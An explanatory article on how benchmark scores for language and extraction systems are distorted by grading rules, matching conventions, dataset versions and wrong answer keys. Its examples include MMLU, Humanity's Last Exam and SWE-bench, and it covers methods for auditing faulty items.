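When a question has no options, the simplest grading rule is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to the gold label. If the label is "$5", exact match gives 0 to "$5.00". Most harnesses clean up the answer and the label before comparing them, for example by lowercasing letters and removing currency signs and punctuation. Cleaning can cause new errors, because a harness that deletes all punctuation turns "5.50" into "550" and would accept it when the correct answer is 550.

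Such failures can affect a large part of a benchmark. Researchers at Stanford AI Lab examined the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, along with models' responses from a HELM leaderboard. About 30 of the questions were faulty: one had a wrong answer key, one was ambiguous, and the other 28 or so had grading problems, such as a rule that accepted "4" but rejected "$4.00". Such a rule penalizes only models that write answers in the rejected format, so the score partly reflects how a model formats its numbers.

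A parser can also fail to find any answer. When Li and colleagues asked their three models to reason step by step, the parser could extract a label from only 88% of responses on ToxiGen and 91% on XSTest. A prompt that improves a model's reasoning can therefore lower its score if the parser can't find the answer in the longer response.

Longer texts, such as translations and summaries, almost never match a reference word for word, so researchers measure how much the two overlap. The best-known measure is BLEU, a standard in machine translation since 2002:

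BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the translation that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to p₄. The brevity penalty lowers the score of a translation that is shorter than the reference.

The BLEU formula does not specify what counts as a word. One program may treat "state-of-the-art" as a single word, while another splits it at the hyphens into seven pieces, which adds several short sequences that a translation can match. Matt Post's 2018 paper *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* showed that scores for the same translations differed by up to 1.8 points between common configurations, mainly because they split and cleaned up the reference differently. Papers had been comparing such scores as if they had been computed the same way. Post released SacreBLEU, a program that processes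 the reference in a standard way and prints a short code identifying the settings.

BLEU cannot recognize a correct answer in different words, which is one reason many testers now use an LLM grader. The grader reads the question, the gold label and the response and judges whether the response is right. It can see that "a quarter past four" means 16:15, but it makes mistakes of its own, and these depend on the grader. If *s* is the share of a model's answers that are truly right, *a* the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then:

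measured score = a × s + b × (1 − s)

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly. A strict grader that accepts 95% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones would give it a score of 76.4%. A lenient grader that accepts 99% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones would score the same answers at 82.2%, almost 6 points higher.

If a grader makes errors at the same rates for every model, the gaps between the models' scores shrink but their expected order stays the same. Graders may not be that consistent, because a fluent and confident wrong answer is easier to accept than a clumsy one. Suppose model X is right 80% of the time and model Y 78%, and the grader accepts 99% of the right answers from both. If it accepts 5% of X's wrong answers and 25% of Y's, X scores 80.2% and Y scores 82.7%.

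Testers can have people mark a sample of each model's responses, estimate *a* and *b* from that sample, and solve the equation for *s*. Testers who keep the raw responses can also re-mark them with another grader without rerunning the models. Without correction or re-marking, scores from two graders are as hard to compare as scores from two prompts.

LLMs can also help find faults in simpler grading rules. When researchers at the Stanford AI Lab gave OpenAI's o1 the GSM8K questions, the answer key and sample responses, 98% of the questions it flagged were faulty. This is easier than grading one response at a time, because the grader sees several models' answers together.

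### Matching rules for entities and relations

Knowledge extraction has all of these problems, and it adds the problem of partly correct answers. Each of the two entities in a predicted relation has boundaries, meaning the words at which it starts and ends, and a type, such as person or organization. A marking rule has to specify which of these must be right. Three rules are common:

- Strict matching requires the right relation, and the exact boundaries and the right type for both entities.
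- Boundary-only matching requires the right relation and exact boundaries but ignores the types.
- Overlap matching requires the right relation and accepts any entity that shares at least one word with the gold entity.

The table below applies them to four gold relations and one model's four predictions. The model names the right relation every time.

| Gold relation | Prediction | Strict | Boundary-only | Overlap |
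|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tim Berners-Lee (person) *founded* World Wide Web Consortium (organization) | Identical | Right | Right | Right |
| Marie Curie (person) *was born in* Warsaw (place) | Identical | Right | Right | Right |
| Press secretary (person) *works for* White House (organization) | White House has the type "place" | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Alan Turing (person) *studied at* King's College (organization) | "College" instead of "King's College" | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

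The model made four predictions and there are four gold relations, so precision, recall and F1 are equal under each matching rule. F1 is 50% (2 of 4) under strict matching, 75% (3 of 4) under boundary-only matching and 100% (4 of 4) under overlap matching.

All of these scores are valid, but they suit different uses. Someone building a database of employers needs to know that the White House is an organization here, and an entry that reads just "College" would be useless. Someone who only wants to find documents that mention a person's education could accept all four predictions. Scores become misleading when a paper reports "F1" without naming the rule, or compares its score with one from a stricter rule.

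Terms can also mislead. *Let's Stop Incorrect Comparisons in End-to-end Relation Extraction!* (Taillé, Guigue and colleagues, 2020) describes a "relaxed" rule that sounds like overlap matching but requires the model to give the right type to at least one word of each entity. The example model would score 75% under both this rule and boundary-only matching, but the two rules accept different predictions. The relaxed rule accepts "College", which has the right type, and rejects "White House", which has the wrong type.

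### Mismatched comparisons in relation extraction

Taillé and colleagues reviewed research on end-to-end relation extraction, in which a system finds both the entities and the relations between them. The most common mistake they found was comparing a new system's boundary-only score with older systems' strict scores. Three of the papers did this on ACE news datasets, which made their new systems look better than they were.

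To measure the advantage, they trained several systems and scored each one under both rules. On ACE05, a widely used set of news texts, boundary-only matching raised F1 by 2.5 to 3 points. One of the three papers reported 63.4% for a 2019 system called DyGIE++ under boundary-only matching, while another system from that year scored 60.2% under strict matching. The difference in matching rules could explain nearly all of this apparent 3.2-point advance.

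The rule hardly mattered on CoNLL04, another news dataset, where one system scored 67.8% under strict matching and 68.0% under boundary-only matching. Each relation in CoNLL04 has one fixed pair of entity types. For example, "lives in" always links a person to a place, so a system that gets the relation right will almost always get the types right too. In ACE05, the part-whole relation can join nine different pairs of types. Because the effect of the rule depends on the dataset, nobody can correct the scores in old papers by subtracting a fixed number of points.

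The choice of averaging method can also change the score. Micro-averaged F1 pools all the relations, while macro-averaged F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for each relation type. Suppose a dataset has 90 relations of a common type and 10 of a rare type, and a system's F1 is 90% on the common type and 30% on the rare one. If the system predicts as many relations of each type as there are in the gold list, its micro-averaged F1 is 84% and its macro-averaged F1 is 60%. Taillé and colleagues found papers using CoNLL04 that differed in the averaging method, the matching rule, the list of entity types and the split between training and test data.

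One 2019 paper described its scoring in words that usually mean strict matching, but its code ignored entity types, required only the last word of each entity to be right, and left out every sentence that contained no relation. Leaving out those sentences made the test easier because a system could not make false predictions on them. Taillé and colleagues could discover the mismatch only by reading the code, and they could not rule out similar problems in papers without public code.

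### Event extraction

An event has more parts than a relation, so researchers have more to disagree about. Given a report that Indonesia carried out an execution of convicts, a system has to find the trigger, the word that signals the event (here "execution"), and give the event a type. It then has to find the arguments, or participants, and identify their roles. Here, Indonesia is the agent and the convicts are the people executed.

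Peng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Details*, examined 116 papers on event extraction from four leading conferences between 2015 and 2022. About 70% of them used the English part of ACE 2005, the same collection as ACE05. Its license forbids sharing processed copies, so each research team has to convert the original files itself. Three conversion programs were in common use, and they produced different tests:

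| Conversion program | Triggers | Arguments | Argument roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE-DYGIE | 5,055 | 6,040 | 22 |
| ACE-OneIE | 5,311 | 8,055 | 22 |
| ACE-Full | 5,349 | 9,683 | 35 |

The smaller versions omit expressions of time and amounts, and the smallest also omits triggers of more than one word. For 63% of the papers, a reader could not tell which of the three versions the researchers had used.

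Peng and colleagues then trained and tested existing systems on versions other than the ones originally used. PAIE lost 15.2 points of F1 on arguments when they moved it to ACE-Full. Another system gained about 3 points when they moved it from ACE-Full to a smaller version, while others lost 6 to 9 points on the same kind of move. The choice of version therefore changes the gaps between systems as well as the general level of scores.

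Scores also depend on the form of a system's output. Some systems choose a label for each phrase on a fixed list of candidates, while others can mark any stretch of text. If a system of the second kind marks "as Chief Executive of" where the gold label is "Chief Executive", the scoring rules determine whether that counts as correct, and many papers didn't state their rules. Converting all outputs to one format changed F1 on arguments by between −2.6 and +2.3 points.

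Papers also differed in how much of the task the system had to do. To find an event's arguments, a system first needs the event's trigger. Of the papers that dealt only with arguments, 95% gave the system the correct triggers, whereas papers on the full task made the system find its own. With the correct triggers, the systems DMBERT and BERT+CRF scored 67.2% and 64.3%. With the predicted triggers they would have to use in practice, they scored 47.2% and 47.1%.

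Peng and colleagues finally scored the systems with one version of the data, one output format and predicted triggers. These are five of the results for arguments:

| System | F1 under its original evaluation | F1 under the common evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| PAIE | 72.7% | 52.7% |
| CLEVE | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| DMBERT | 57.2% | 54.8% |
| EEQA | 53.1% | 36.4% |
| BERT+CRF | 42.5% | 48.6% |

PAIE fell from first place to third, and EEQA went from more than 10 points ahead of BERT+CRF to 12 points behind it. The original work on BERT+CRF reported no argument score, so the 42.5% comes from Peng and colleagues' own run of the system.

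Huang, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *TextEE*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 14 methods and 16 datasets. They also split each dataset into training and test parts in five different ways and averaged the results, since a single split can be uneven. In one common version of ACE05, for example, the training part contains 33 event types, while the part used for tuning contains only 21. No method was clearly best at finding triggers or at the full task. Huang and colleagues suggest that some improvements in earlier papers came from the choice of data.

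Huang and colleagues also found a gap in the standard rule for arguments, which checks an argument's position, its role and the type of event but not which event it belongs to. If a sentence describes an attack in Paris and another in Lyon, a system can swap the two places and still get full marks. They added a score that also requires the right event. On CASIE, a dataset of cybersecurity news, the OneIE system led DyGIE++ by 54.2% to 36.4% under the old rule but trailed it by 22.1% to 29.5% under the new one, because OneIE had attached many correct arguments to the wrong events. On ACE05 the new rule lowered OneIE's score by only about 5 points, so readers could not have predicted its poor result on CASIE from the old scores.

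### Open information extraction

The benchmarks above fix the list of relations in advance, but open information extraction does not. A system returns each fact as a subject, a predicate and an object, mostly in words from the source sentence. The same fact can therefore be written in many acceptable ways, and exact match against a single gold version would reject most of them.

CaRB, a benchmark from 2019, deals with this by giving partial credit for shared words. *A Survey on Neural Open Information Extraction* (2022) describes its scorer, which first calculates how well each prediction matches each gold fact. For precision, it pairs every prediction with a different gold fact, starting with the best match, and averages the results. For recall, several gold facts may be matched to the same prediction, so a system doesn't lose credit for putting two facts into one long statement.

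*CaRB* (Bhardwaj, Aggarwal and Mausam, 2019) reports that its benchmark ranked one pair of systems in the opposite order to OIE2016, the previous benchmark, and that human judges agreed with CaRB. That was some reason to think CaRB an improvement, but one pair is weak evidence for a whole benchmark, and later researchers found serious faults in CaRB's scorer.

*BenchIE* (Gashteovski, Yu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the main fault with a sentence about a senator who is confident of having enough votes to block a measure with procedural actions. An extraction that ends in "sufficient votes" is correct, and CaRB gives it a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.50. An extraction that ends in "sufficient actions" is false, since the senator has votes and not actions, but it gets the same scores because all its words occur in the right part of the gold fact. The equally false "sufficient procedural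 actions" gets a recall of 0.56, higher than the correct answer's.

Gashteovski and colleagues tried to list every acceptable form of every fact in their own benchmark, BenchIE, and to accept nothing else. Two experts spent 80 hours each on 300 of CaRB's sentences and listed 136,357 acceptable extractions, which express 1,350 different facts. CaRB has 783 gold extractions for the same sentences. A system gets credit for each fact only once, however many versions it returns.

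The six systems tested had an average F1 about 25 points lower on BenchIE than on CaRB. The researchers also built a deliberately bad system that takes each verb as the predicate, everything before it as the subject and everything after it as the object. It scored 3% on BenchIE but 36% on CaRB, where it beat one of the six real systems and had the highest recall of all, at 70%.

The ranking changed too. The neural system M²OIE came first on CaRB with 61%, but on BenchIE it scored 23%, behind the older rule-based systems ClausIE and MinIE, which each scored 34%. Neural systems tend to produce long extractions, which cover more of the gold words and so get high recall on CaRB.

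BenchIE is small and expensive to extend, and it covers only facts that a verb expresses. It also counts any extraction outside its list of correct extractions as an error. The experts checked the outputs of the six systems and added correct versions they had missed, but a later system that words its facts differently could still have correct extractions marked wrong. The bad system's very low score is therefore strong evidence that BenchIE rejects nonsense, but weaker evidence that it accepts everything it should.

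A simpler experiment kept CaRB's gold facts and changed only the scorer. *OpenIE6* (2020) introduced a system of that name, which consists of an extractor called CIGL-OIE and a component that splits lists joined by "and" or "or" into separate facts. The table gives their F1 under four scorers, with and without the splitting component:

| Scorer | CIGL-OIE (no splitting) | OpenIE6 (with splitting) |
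|---|---|---|
| CaRB | 54.0% | 52.7% |
| CaRB, with each prediction matched to only one gold fact | 42.8% | 46.4% |
| OIE2016 | 59.2% | 65.6% |
| Wire57 | 36.8% | 40.0% |

OpenIE6's score runs from 40.0% to 65.6% depending on the scorer. Splitting lists looks harmful under CaRB and helpful under the other three scorers because CaRB's recall rule lets one extraction count for several gold facts. From "Ana speaks French and German", a system that does not split lists returns one fact, which CaRB counts for both gold facts, so splitting does not raise recall. Two of the researchers judged extractions from 100 sentences with such lists, without knowing which system had produced them. OpenIE6 returned 222 correct facts and CIGL-OIE 131, with about the same precision. Splitting clearly helped on these sentences, but CaRB's scores did not reflect the gain. The judges had helped to build OpenIE6,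 but it is hard to see how bias could have favored it if they did not know which outputs were its own.

*CompactIE* (2022) reports a similar case from another system, whose extractions for one sentence were more complete than both a rival's and the gold list. CaRB's scorer gave these extractions an F1 of 39.7% and the rival's 62.0%. Developers tune their systems on CaRB, so they may also be training them to produce the kind of extraction that CaRB scores highly.

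### When a language model writes the facts

Older extraction systems mostly pointed to words in a text, so a scorer could compare positions. An LLM usually writes the facts it extracts as new text. Given a sentence saying that Tim Berners-Lee founded the World Wide Web Consortium in 1994, it might write "W3C was established by Berners-Lee". This is correct, but the source sentence does not contain "W3C" or "established", the order is different, and the model gives no positions.

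Peng and colleagues ran into an early form of this problem with smaller models that generate text. If such a model returns "Twitter" and the name occurs twice in the passage, a scorer can't tell which occurrence the answer refers to. They assigned repeated answers in order of appearance and discarded any answer that did not exactly match a phrase on the list of candidates. Discarding invented entities keeps them from lowering precision. That may be fair for a product that filters its output the same way, but it hides errors that a user of the raw output would see.

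The first tests of LLMs on event extraction kept the existing scoring rules. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 16 solved examples and required exact positions for triggers. Its average F1 was 35.2%, or 12.3% when the event type also had to be right. OneIE, a system trained on the datasets, scored 73.5% and 69.5%. These results are weak evidence about today's models, and even in 2023 the scores did not separate models that overlooked an event from those that understood it but chose a neighboring word as its trigger. Some of the failures were real, since a manual check found that the LLMs often reported events that were not in the text.

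For facts in free text, a tester can still use exact match, ask an LLM grader whether a predicted fact means the same as a gold fact, or check each prediction against the source text. Suppose the gold list for a document has 10 facts and a model also writes 10. Six match gold facts word for word, two express gold facts in other words, one is true but not on the gold list, and one is false.

- Exact match gives a precision and a recall of 60%, so F1 is 60%.
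- A grader that recognizes paraphrases raises both to 80%, so F1 is 80%.
- If the grader also accepts the fact that is true but missing from the list, precision rises to 90% while recall stays at 80%, and F1 is about 85%.

The second and third methods are fairer to the model, but their scores again depend on the grader. A lenient grader might accept "Berners-Lee worked at W3C" as a paraphrase of the statement that he founded it. The number of facts is also less certain. A model can write "Tim Berners-Lee founded W3C in 1994" as one fact or as two, so a single error can count as one wrong fact out of one or one out of two.

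Researchers still test LLM-based systems on the older datasets. *Automated Knowledge Graph Construction using Large Language Models and Sentence Complexity Modelling* (2025) evaluates such a system on CaRB and three other datasets. For two of these, REBEL and Wiki-NRE, it uses the same 1,000 examples as an earlier LLM-based system, so the two systems can be compared directly. Comparison on CaRB was harder because the researchers found only 50 different sentences on the project's public page, while the original paper reported 1,282 in one part of the dataset. Scores on those 50 sentences and on the full set would both be called CaRB scores, and a reader who saw only the numbers could not tell that they came from different tests.

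## Wrong answer keys in question-answering and coding benchmarks

Even a perfect grader gives the wrong mark when the answer key is wrong. To check a key, someone has to solve every item again, and on a hard test only an expert can do that. Stanford AI Lab says developers rarely revise a benchmark after release because this takes so much work.

### How answer keys go wrong

The simplest fault is a key that lists the wrong option. One MMLU question asks for the best current way to prevent future outbreaks of Ebola, and the answer in its key is to send army teams from the EU and the USA to West Africa. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, traced the question to a textbook quiz that gives a different answer. They suspect that many of the errors in MMLU's virology questions arose during the conversion from quiz to benchmark.

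Converting existing questions into a benchmark can damage the questions as well as the answer key. In some of MMLU's college chemistry questions that originally ran over several lines, part of the question became option A, the original options moved down one letter, and the last one was lost. A key of B now points to the original option A. Other questions have no right answer, perhaps because someone cut five options to four and removed the correct one. In ThaiExam, a benchmark made from Thai school and investment exams, Stanford AI Lab found that scanning software had misread the Thai numeral seven as three.

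Translation can also make a correct answer key wrong. In British English, a train that arrives at "half four" arrives at 16:30. The German phrase "halb vier" looks like a word-for-word equivalent but means 15:30, so a literally translated question no longer matches its key. A translated law question may keep a key that is correct only in the country the question came from.

Some questions have more than one right answer. In an MMLU logic question, the key lists (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong. Both mean "F and L and not C", so a model that picks the second is marked wrong for a correct answer. Other questions leave out information the reader needs. An econometrics question refers to "the VAR model of equation 16" but doesn't include the equation. MMLU's professional law questions assume US law, but not all of them specify it. For a global facts question about corruption in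 Ethiopia in 2013, two reputable sources disagree on the answer.

Errors also spread when one benchmark reuses another's answer keys. JudgeBench tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers, and its knowledge questions use the keys from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. If an MMLU-Pro key is wrong, a model gains credit on JudgeBench for preferring the wrong answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) flagged 14 of 97 of these questions as likely errors. The paper also reports faults caused by mechanical labeling rules. In one question about business etiquette in Japan, the answer labeled better includes the claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

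Coding benchmarks use software tests as the answer key, and a test can reject a correct solution. In an example OpenAI gives from SWE-bench Verified, the task is to make a program called Pyreverse read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other function name fails.

Tests can also check for work that the task doesn't mention. Another SWE-bench Verified task came from a code change that fixed three problems in a mathematical function, but the task describes only one of them. The tests cover all three, so models often made the requested repair and still failed. Both faults arise because the original programmers wrote the tests to check their own change and had no reason to allow for other solutions.

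Weak tests can let incorrect code pass. Suppose a task asks for a function that sorts names without regard to capitalization, but the only test uses lowercase names. A function that handles capitals wrongly can still pass. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Yu and colleagues that 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified have insufficient tests.

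### Error rates in MMLU

Gema and colleagues had 14 experts check 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each of the 57 subjects. For each question, the experts decided whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the key listed that option. They looked up the original source when they could find it.

More than 9% of the sampled questions had a fault, but the estimate for the whole of MMLU is lower, at 6.49%. The two figures differ because subjects vary in size, and a sample of 100 from each gives the small ones too much weight. The estimate for the whole test weights each subject by its size:

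error rate of the test = sum over subjects of (subject's share of all questions × subject's error rate)

Suppose a test has 1,500 law questions, 5% of them faulty, and 150 virology questions, 57% of them faulty. Equal-sized samples from the two subjects would suggest an overall error rate of 31%, but the true rate across all 1,650 questions is 9.7%.

The errors are spread very unevenly across subjects. Virology was by far the worst, with 57% of its questions faulty. About a third of the virology questions had a wrong key, and most of the other faulty ones were unclear. More than 20% of the questions on logical fallacies and college chemistry were also faulty. The overall figure of 6.49% therefore includes unclear questions as well as wrong keys.

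The experts did not always agree with each other. For five subjects, three annotators judged the same questions, and Gema and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The experts agreed perfectly on whether formal logic questions had any error (kappa of 1.0), but agreed less on virology (0.67) and human sexuality (0.64). A different group of experts might have reported a somewhat different error rate for those two subjects.

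In a preprint of December 1, 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder compared MMLU's answer keys with the answers of 12 language models. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 questions to four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same option, but the key listed a different one. The researchers could settle 63 of these cases, and the key was wrong in all 63. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of them.

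One of the disputed questions asks what happens to US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) when the country imports an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. This is correct because the purchase adds the same amount to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

MMLU-Redux, the set of questions that Gema and colleagues had checked, already included corrections for 34 of the 63 wrong keys, and the other 29 were new. But MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys in total among the 5,406 questions, so the new search missed 51 of them, or 60%. Together, the two checks bring the number of known wrong keys to 114, about 2.1% of the questions. The true share is probably higher, since the new search covered only questions on which all 12 models agreed.

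### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 public questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, attracted in part by a $500,000 prize pool. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the contributors, describes how they chose the questions. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models could not solve, and these went on to human reviewers.

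The filter makes the test hard, but it also concentrates errors, because a model that answers correctly will "fail" a question with a wrong key. Let *e* be the share of faulty questions among those submitted, *f* the chance that models fail a faulty question, and *g* the chance that they fail a sound one. Then:

share of faulty questions after the filter = (e × f) ÷ (e × f + (1 − e) × g)

If 5% of submitted questions are faulty, and models fail 95% of the faulty questions and 20% of the sound ones, then a filter that keeps only the questions models fail will produce a set in which 20% are faulty. Human reviewers have to remove them. The reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) all had graduate degrees, but they did not have to verify an answer in full if that would take more than about five minutes.

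In 2025 FutureHouse, an organization that builds AI agents for scientific research, used human experts and its own software to check HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It concluded that 29% of them, give or take 3.7 points, had answers that conflict with published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions. One disputed question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the answer in the key is oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only about five atoms of oganesson, that it may be a solid, and that researchers don't count it as terrestrial matter.

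HLE's makers replied with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, and reported that experts disagreed with the answer key on about 18% of them. The figure would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to count a question as disputed, a rule they thought was close to FutureHouse's. Much of the gap between their 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may therefore come from how much disagreement each review required. Both figures apply to a fairly small part of HLE, since biology, medicine and chemistry together make up 18% of its questions, while mathematics makes up 41%.

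In a later audit, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted all 2,500 questions on the test using outside experts, repeated attempts by several models, and a final decision by their own reviewers. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689, for example because experts disagreed or the answer rested on an unusual assumption.

These numbers don't mean that only 27% of HLE's keys were right, because the team was strict about what it accepted unchanged and also recorded faults in the written solutions accompanying the questions, which don't affect a model's score. The change in models' scores gives a rough idea of how many errors mattered. Eight models gained an average of 7 to 10 points on the revised test, and 30 to 40 points on questions whose original question or answer was wrong. If nearly all of the overall gain came from those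 questions, they make up about a quarter of the test.

### Two audits of coding benchmarks

The screening before SWE-bench Verified's release did not remove every faulty task. In February 2026, OpenAI published a second audit, which covered the 138 of the 500 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported.

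The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description did not. In 18.8%, they checked for functions that the description did not mention, and another 5.1% had other faults. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its results page.

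The recommendation lasted less than five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks and estimates that about 30% of them are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of all 731) broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) broken.

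The two reviews differed most on weak tests, which the engineers judged to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents and researcher. Weak tests may be harder to notice because they cause no visible failure. The best model had reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, so if only 70% of the tasks are sound, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests may explain some of those passes, but the model may also have guessed unstated requirements or known the original solution.

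OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), an industry article that dates the audit to July 8, argues that buyers who used SWE-Bench Pro scores that year relied on a test in which nearly a third of the tasks were defective.

### Why an audit of disputed items can't give the overall error rate

OpenAI audited 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because a strong model kept failing them. Such tasks are more likely than others to have faulty tests, so it would be a mistake to conclude that 59.4% of the whole benchmark is faulty. The overall rate also depends on the tasks that nobody audited:

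overall error rate = (share of items audited × error rate among them) + (share not audited × error rate among them)

At least 16.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, because 59.4% of the tasks in a group that makes up 27.6% of the benchmark are faulty. If 5% of the other 362 tasks are faulty, the overall rate is 20%, and if 20% of them are, it is 31%.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measured how often the official answers were disputed in VQA v2, a test of questions about images in which ten people answered each question. It counted an official answer as disputed if at most three of the ten had given it. Of the questions that all the models failed, 53% had a disputed answer, compared with 13% of all questions. Estimating the rate for the whole test from the failures alone would therefore have overstated it about fourfold.

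A better design samples the undisputed items too. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical exam questions, had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 612 answer keys without knowing how any other model had answered. The questions came from three groups:

| Group of questions | Keys judged | Flagged after a second review |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve models missed | 107 | 65 (61%) |
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 (13%) |
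| All twelve models solved (random sample) | 60 | 0 |

Finding no errors in a sample of 60 is encouraging, but a sample that small can easily miss a rare fault. Even if the true error rate were 5%, about one such sample in 20 would contain no errors. The auditor, Claude, was also a language model. If all twelve models had learned the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, Claude might well have learned it too. Doctors have yet to review the flagged questions, most of which Claude did not consider simply wrong. Of the 60 in the middle group, it rated only 4 as wrong and 2 as outdated, and it thought the rest were ambiguous or had a second defensible answer.

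Errors are often, but not always, concentrated among hard questions. *Hard or Mislabeled?* also examined AdVQA, whose makers kept questions that had fooled a model. AdVQA had a lower share of disputed answers than VQA v2, which the researchers had not expected.

### Finding errors from the pattern of models' answers

Expert review is the most reliable way to judge a single item, but it is too slow to repeat often on thousands of items. Several methods therefore use models' answers to choose which items experts should check first.

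The simplest way to find wrong answer keys is to look for items on which strong models agree with each other but disagree with the key, as Yue and Vance did. In 2025, Nahum and colleagues used a variant to look for errors in factual-consistency datasets. They had a group of LLMs judge each label and flagged the labels that the group rejected. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because models train on much of the same text and can share a misconception.

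Stanford AI Lab describes a method, set out in full in *Fantastic Bugs* (2025), that uses correlations to find suspect items. On a sound item, models that do well on the rest of the test should do better than others. If the models that get an item "right" tend to be the weaker ones, the key may be wrong. *Fantastic Bugs* computes three such statistics, each comparing results on one item with results on other items or with the total score, and ranks the items by how suspicious they look. The statistics flag different items, and none found all 88 known faults in a set of math problems.

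Item response theory describes the same pattern with an explicit model. Psychologists developed it to analyze exams, and it treats the probability of a right answer as depending on both the test-taker and the item. In its basic two-parameter form:

P(right answer) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* describes how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance. Land and Bikel use a version with two more parameters:

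P(match with the key) = c + (d − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The parameter *c* is the probability for a very weak model, which for a question with four options is about 0.25. The parameter *d* is the probability for an extremely strong model. On a sound item *d* should be close to 1. If the key is wrong, *d* should be close to 0, because the better a model is, the more reliably it picks the right option and loses the point. With *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.25, the formula gives these probabilities:

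| Model's ability (θ) | Sound key (d = 1) | Wrong key (d = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (weak) | 34% | 22% |
| 0 (average) | 63% | 13% |
| 2 (strong) | 91% | 3% |

For each item, Land and Bikel fit one curve with *d* = 1 and another with *d* = 0. They then compare the log-likelihoods, which measure how well each curve accounts for the models' actual answers:

score = log-likelihood with d = 0 − log-likelihood with d = 1

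A positive score means that a wrong key explains the models' answers better than a correct key does. Across 114 models and seven benchmarks, the method flagged 874 of 19,164 items.

Wang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 as an agent to inspect the files of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, including the instructions, answer keys and any tests. The agent had to cite evidence for every fault and rate how serious it was. It reported a major fault, one that makes a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of the tasks. The rates were lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%) and highest in medicine (41.5%) and AI safety (42.2%), where grading rules are often more complicated.

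The next table shows how often reviewers confirmed the flags from these methods and how many faults the methods found. The figures come from different benchmarks and use different standards of proof, so they don't show which method is best.

| Method | Flags confirmed | Who confirmed them | Share of faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve models agree against the key (EconoTimes) | 63 of 69 | Researchers and earlier expert review | 34 of 85 known wrong keys |
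| Correlations (Stanford AI Lab) | Up to 84% of the top 50 | Human experts | Varies with the statistic |
| Item response theory (Land and Bikel) | 95% of the top 200 | GPT-5.4 | Slightly more than half |
| Agent audit (Wang and colleagues) | 41 of 56 major faults (73%) | Human experts | 14 of 21 faults in Terminal-Bench 2 |

"Slightly more than half" is calculated from Land and Bikel's results. GPT-5.4 judged 81% of the flagged items and 3% of the others to be wrong or a matter of opinion, which gives about 710 faulty items that were flagged and about 550 that were not. The 95% figure also calls for some caution because a language model did the judging. When people reviewed the top items, they found that GPT-5.4 sometimes defended a key that was a matter of opinion. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the key, reached 91.5% on the same 200-item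 measure. With only seven models available, the simple count did slightly better than item response theory.

In the agent audit, reviewers fully confirmed 73% of the findings they sampled, or 91% counting those that were partly correct. If the 73% rate held for all the benchmarks, about 19% of the tasks would have a confirmed major fault, but the sample came from only 12 benchmarks. The agent found more major faults when it had records of earlier attempts at the tasks. Without those records, it had rated only about half of these faults as major.

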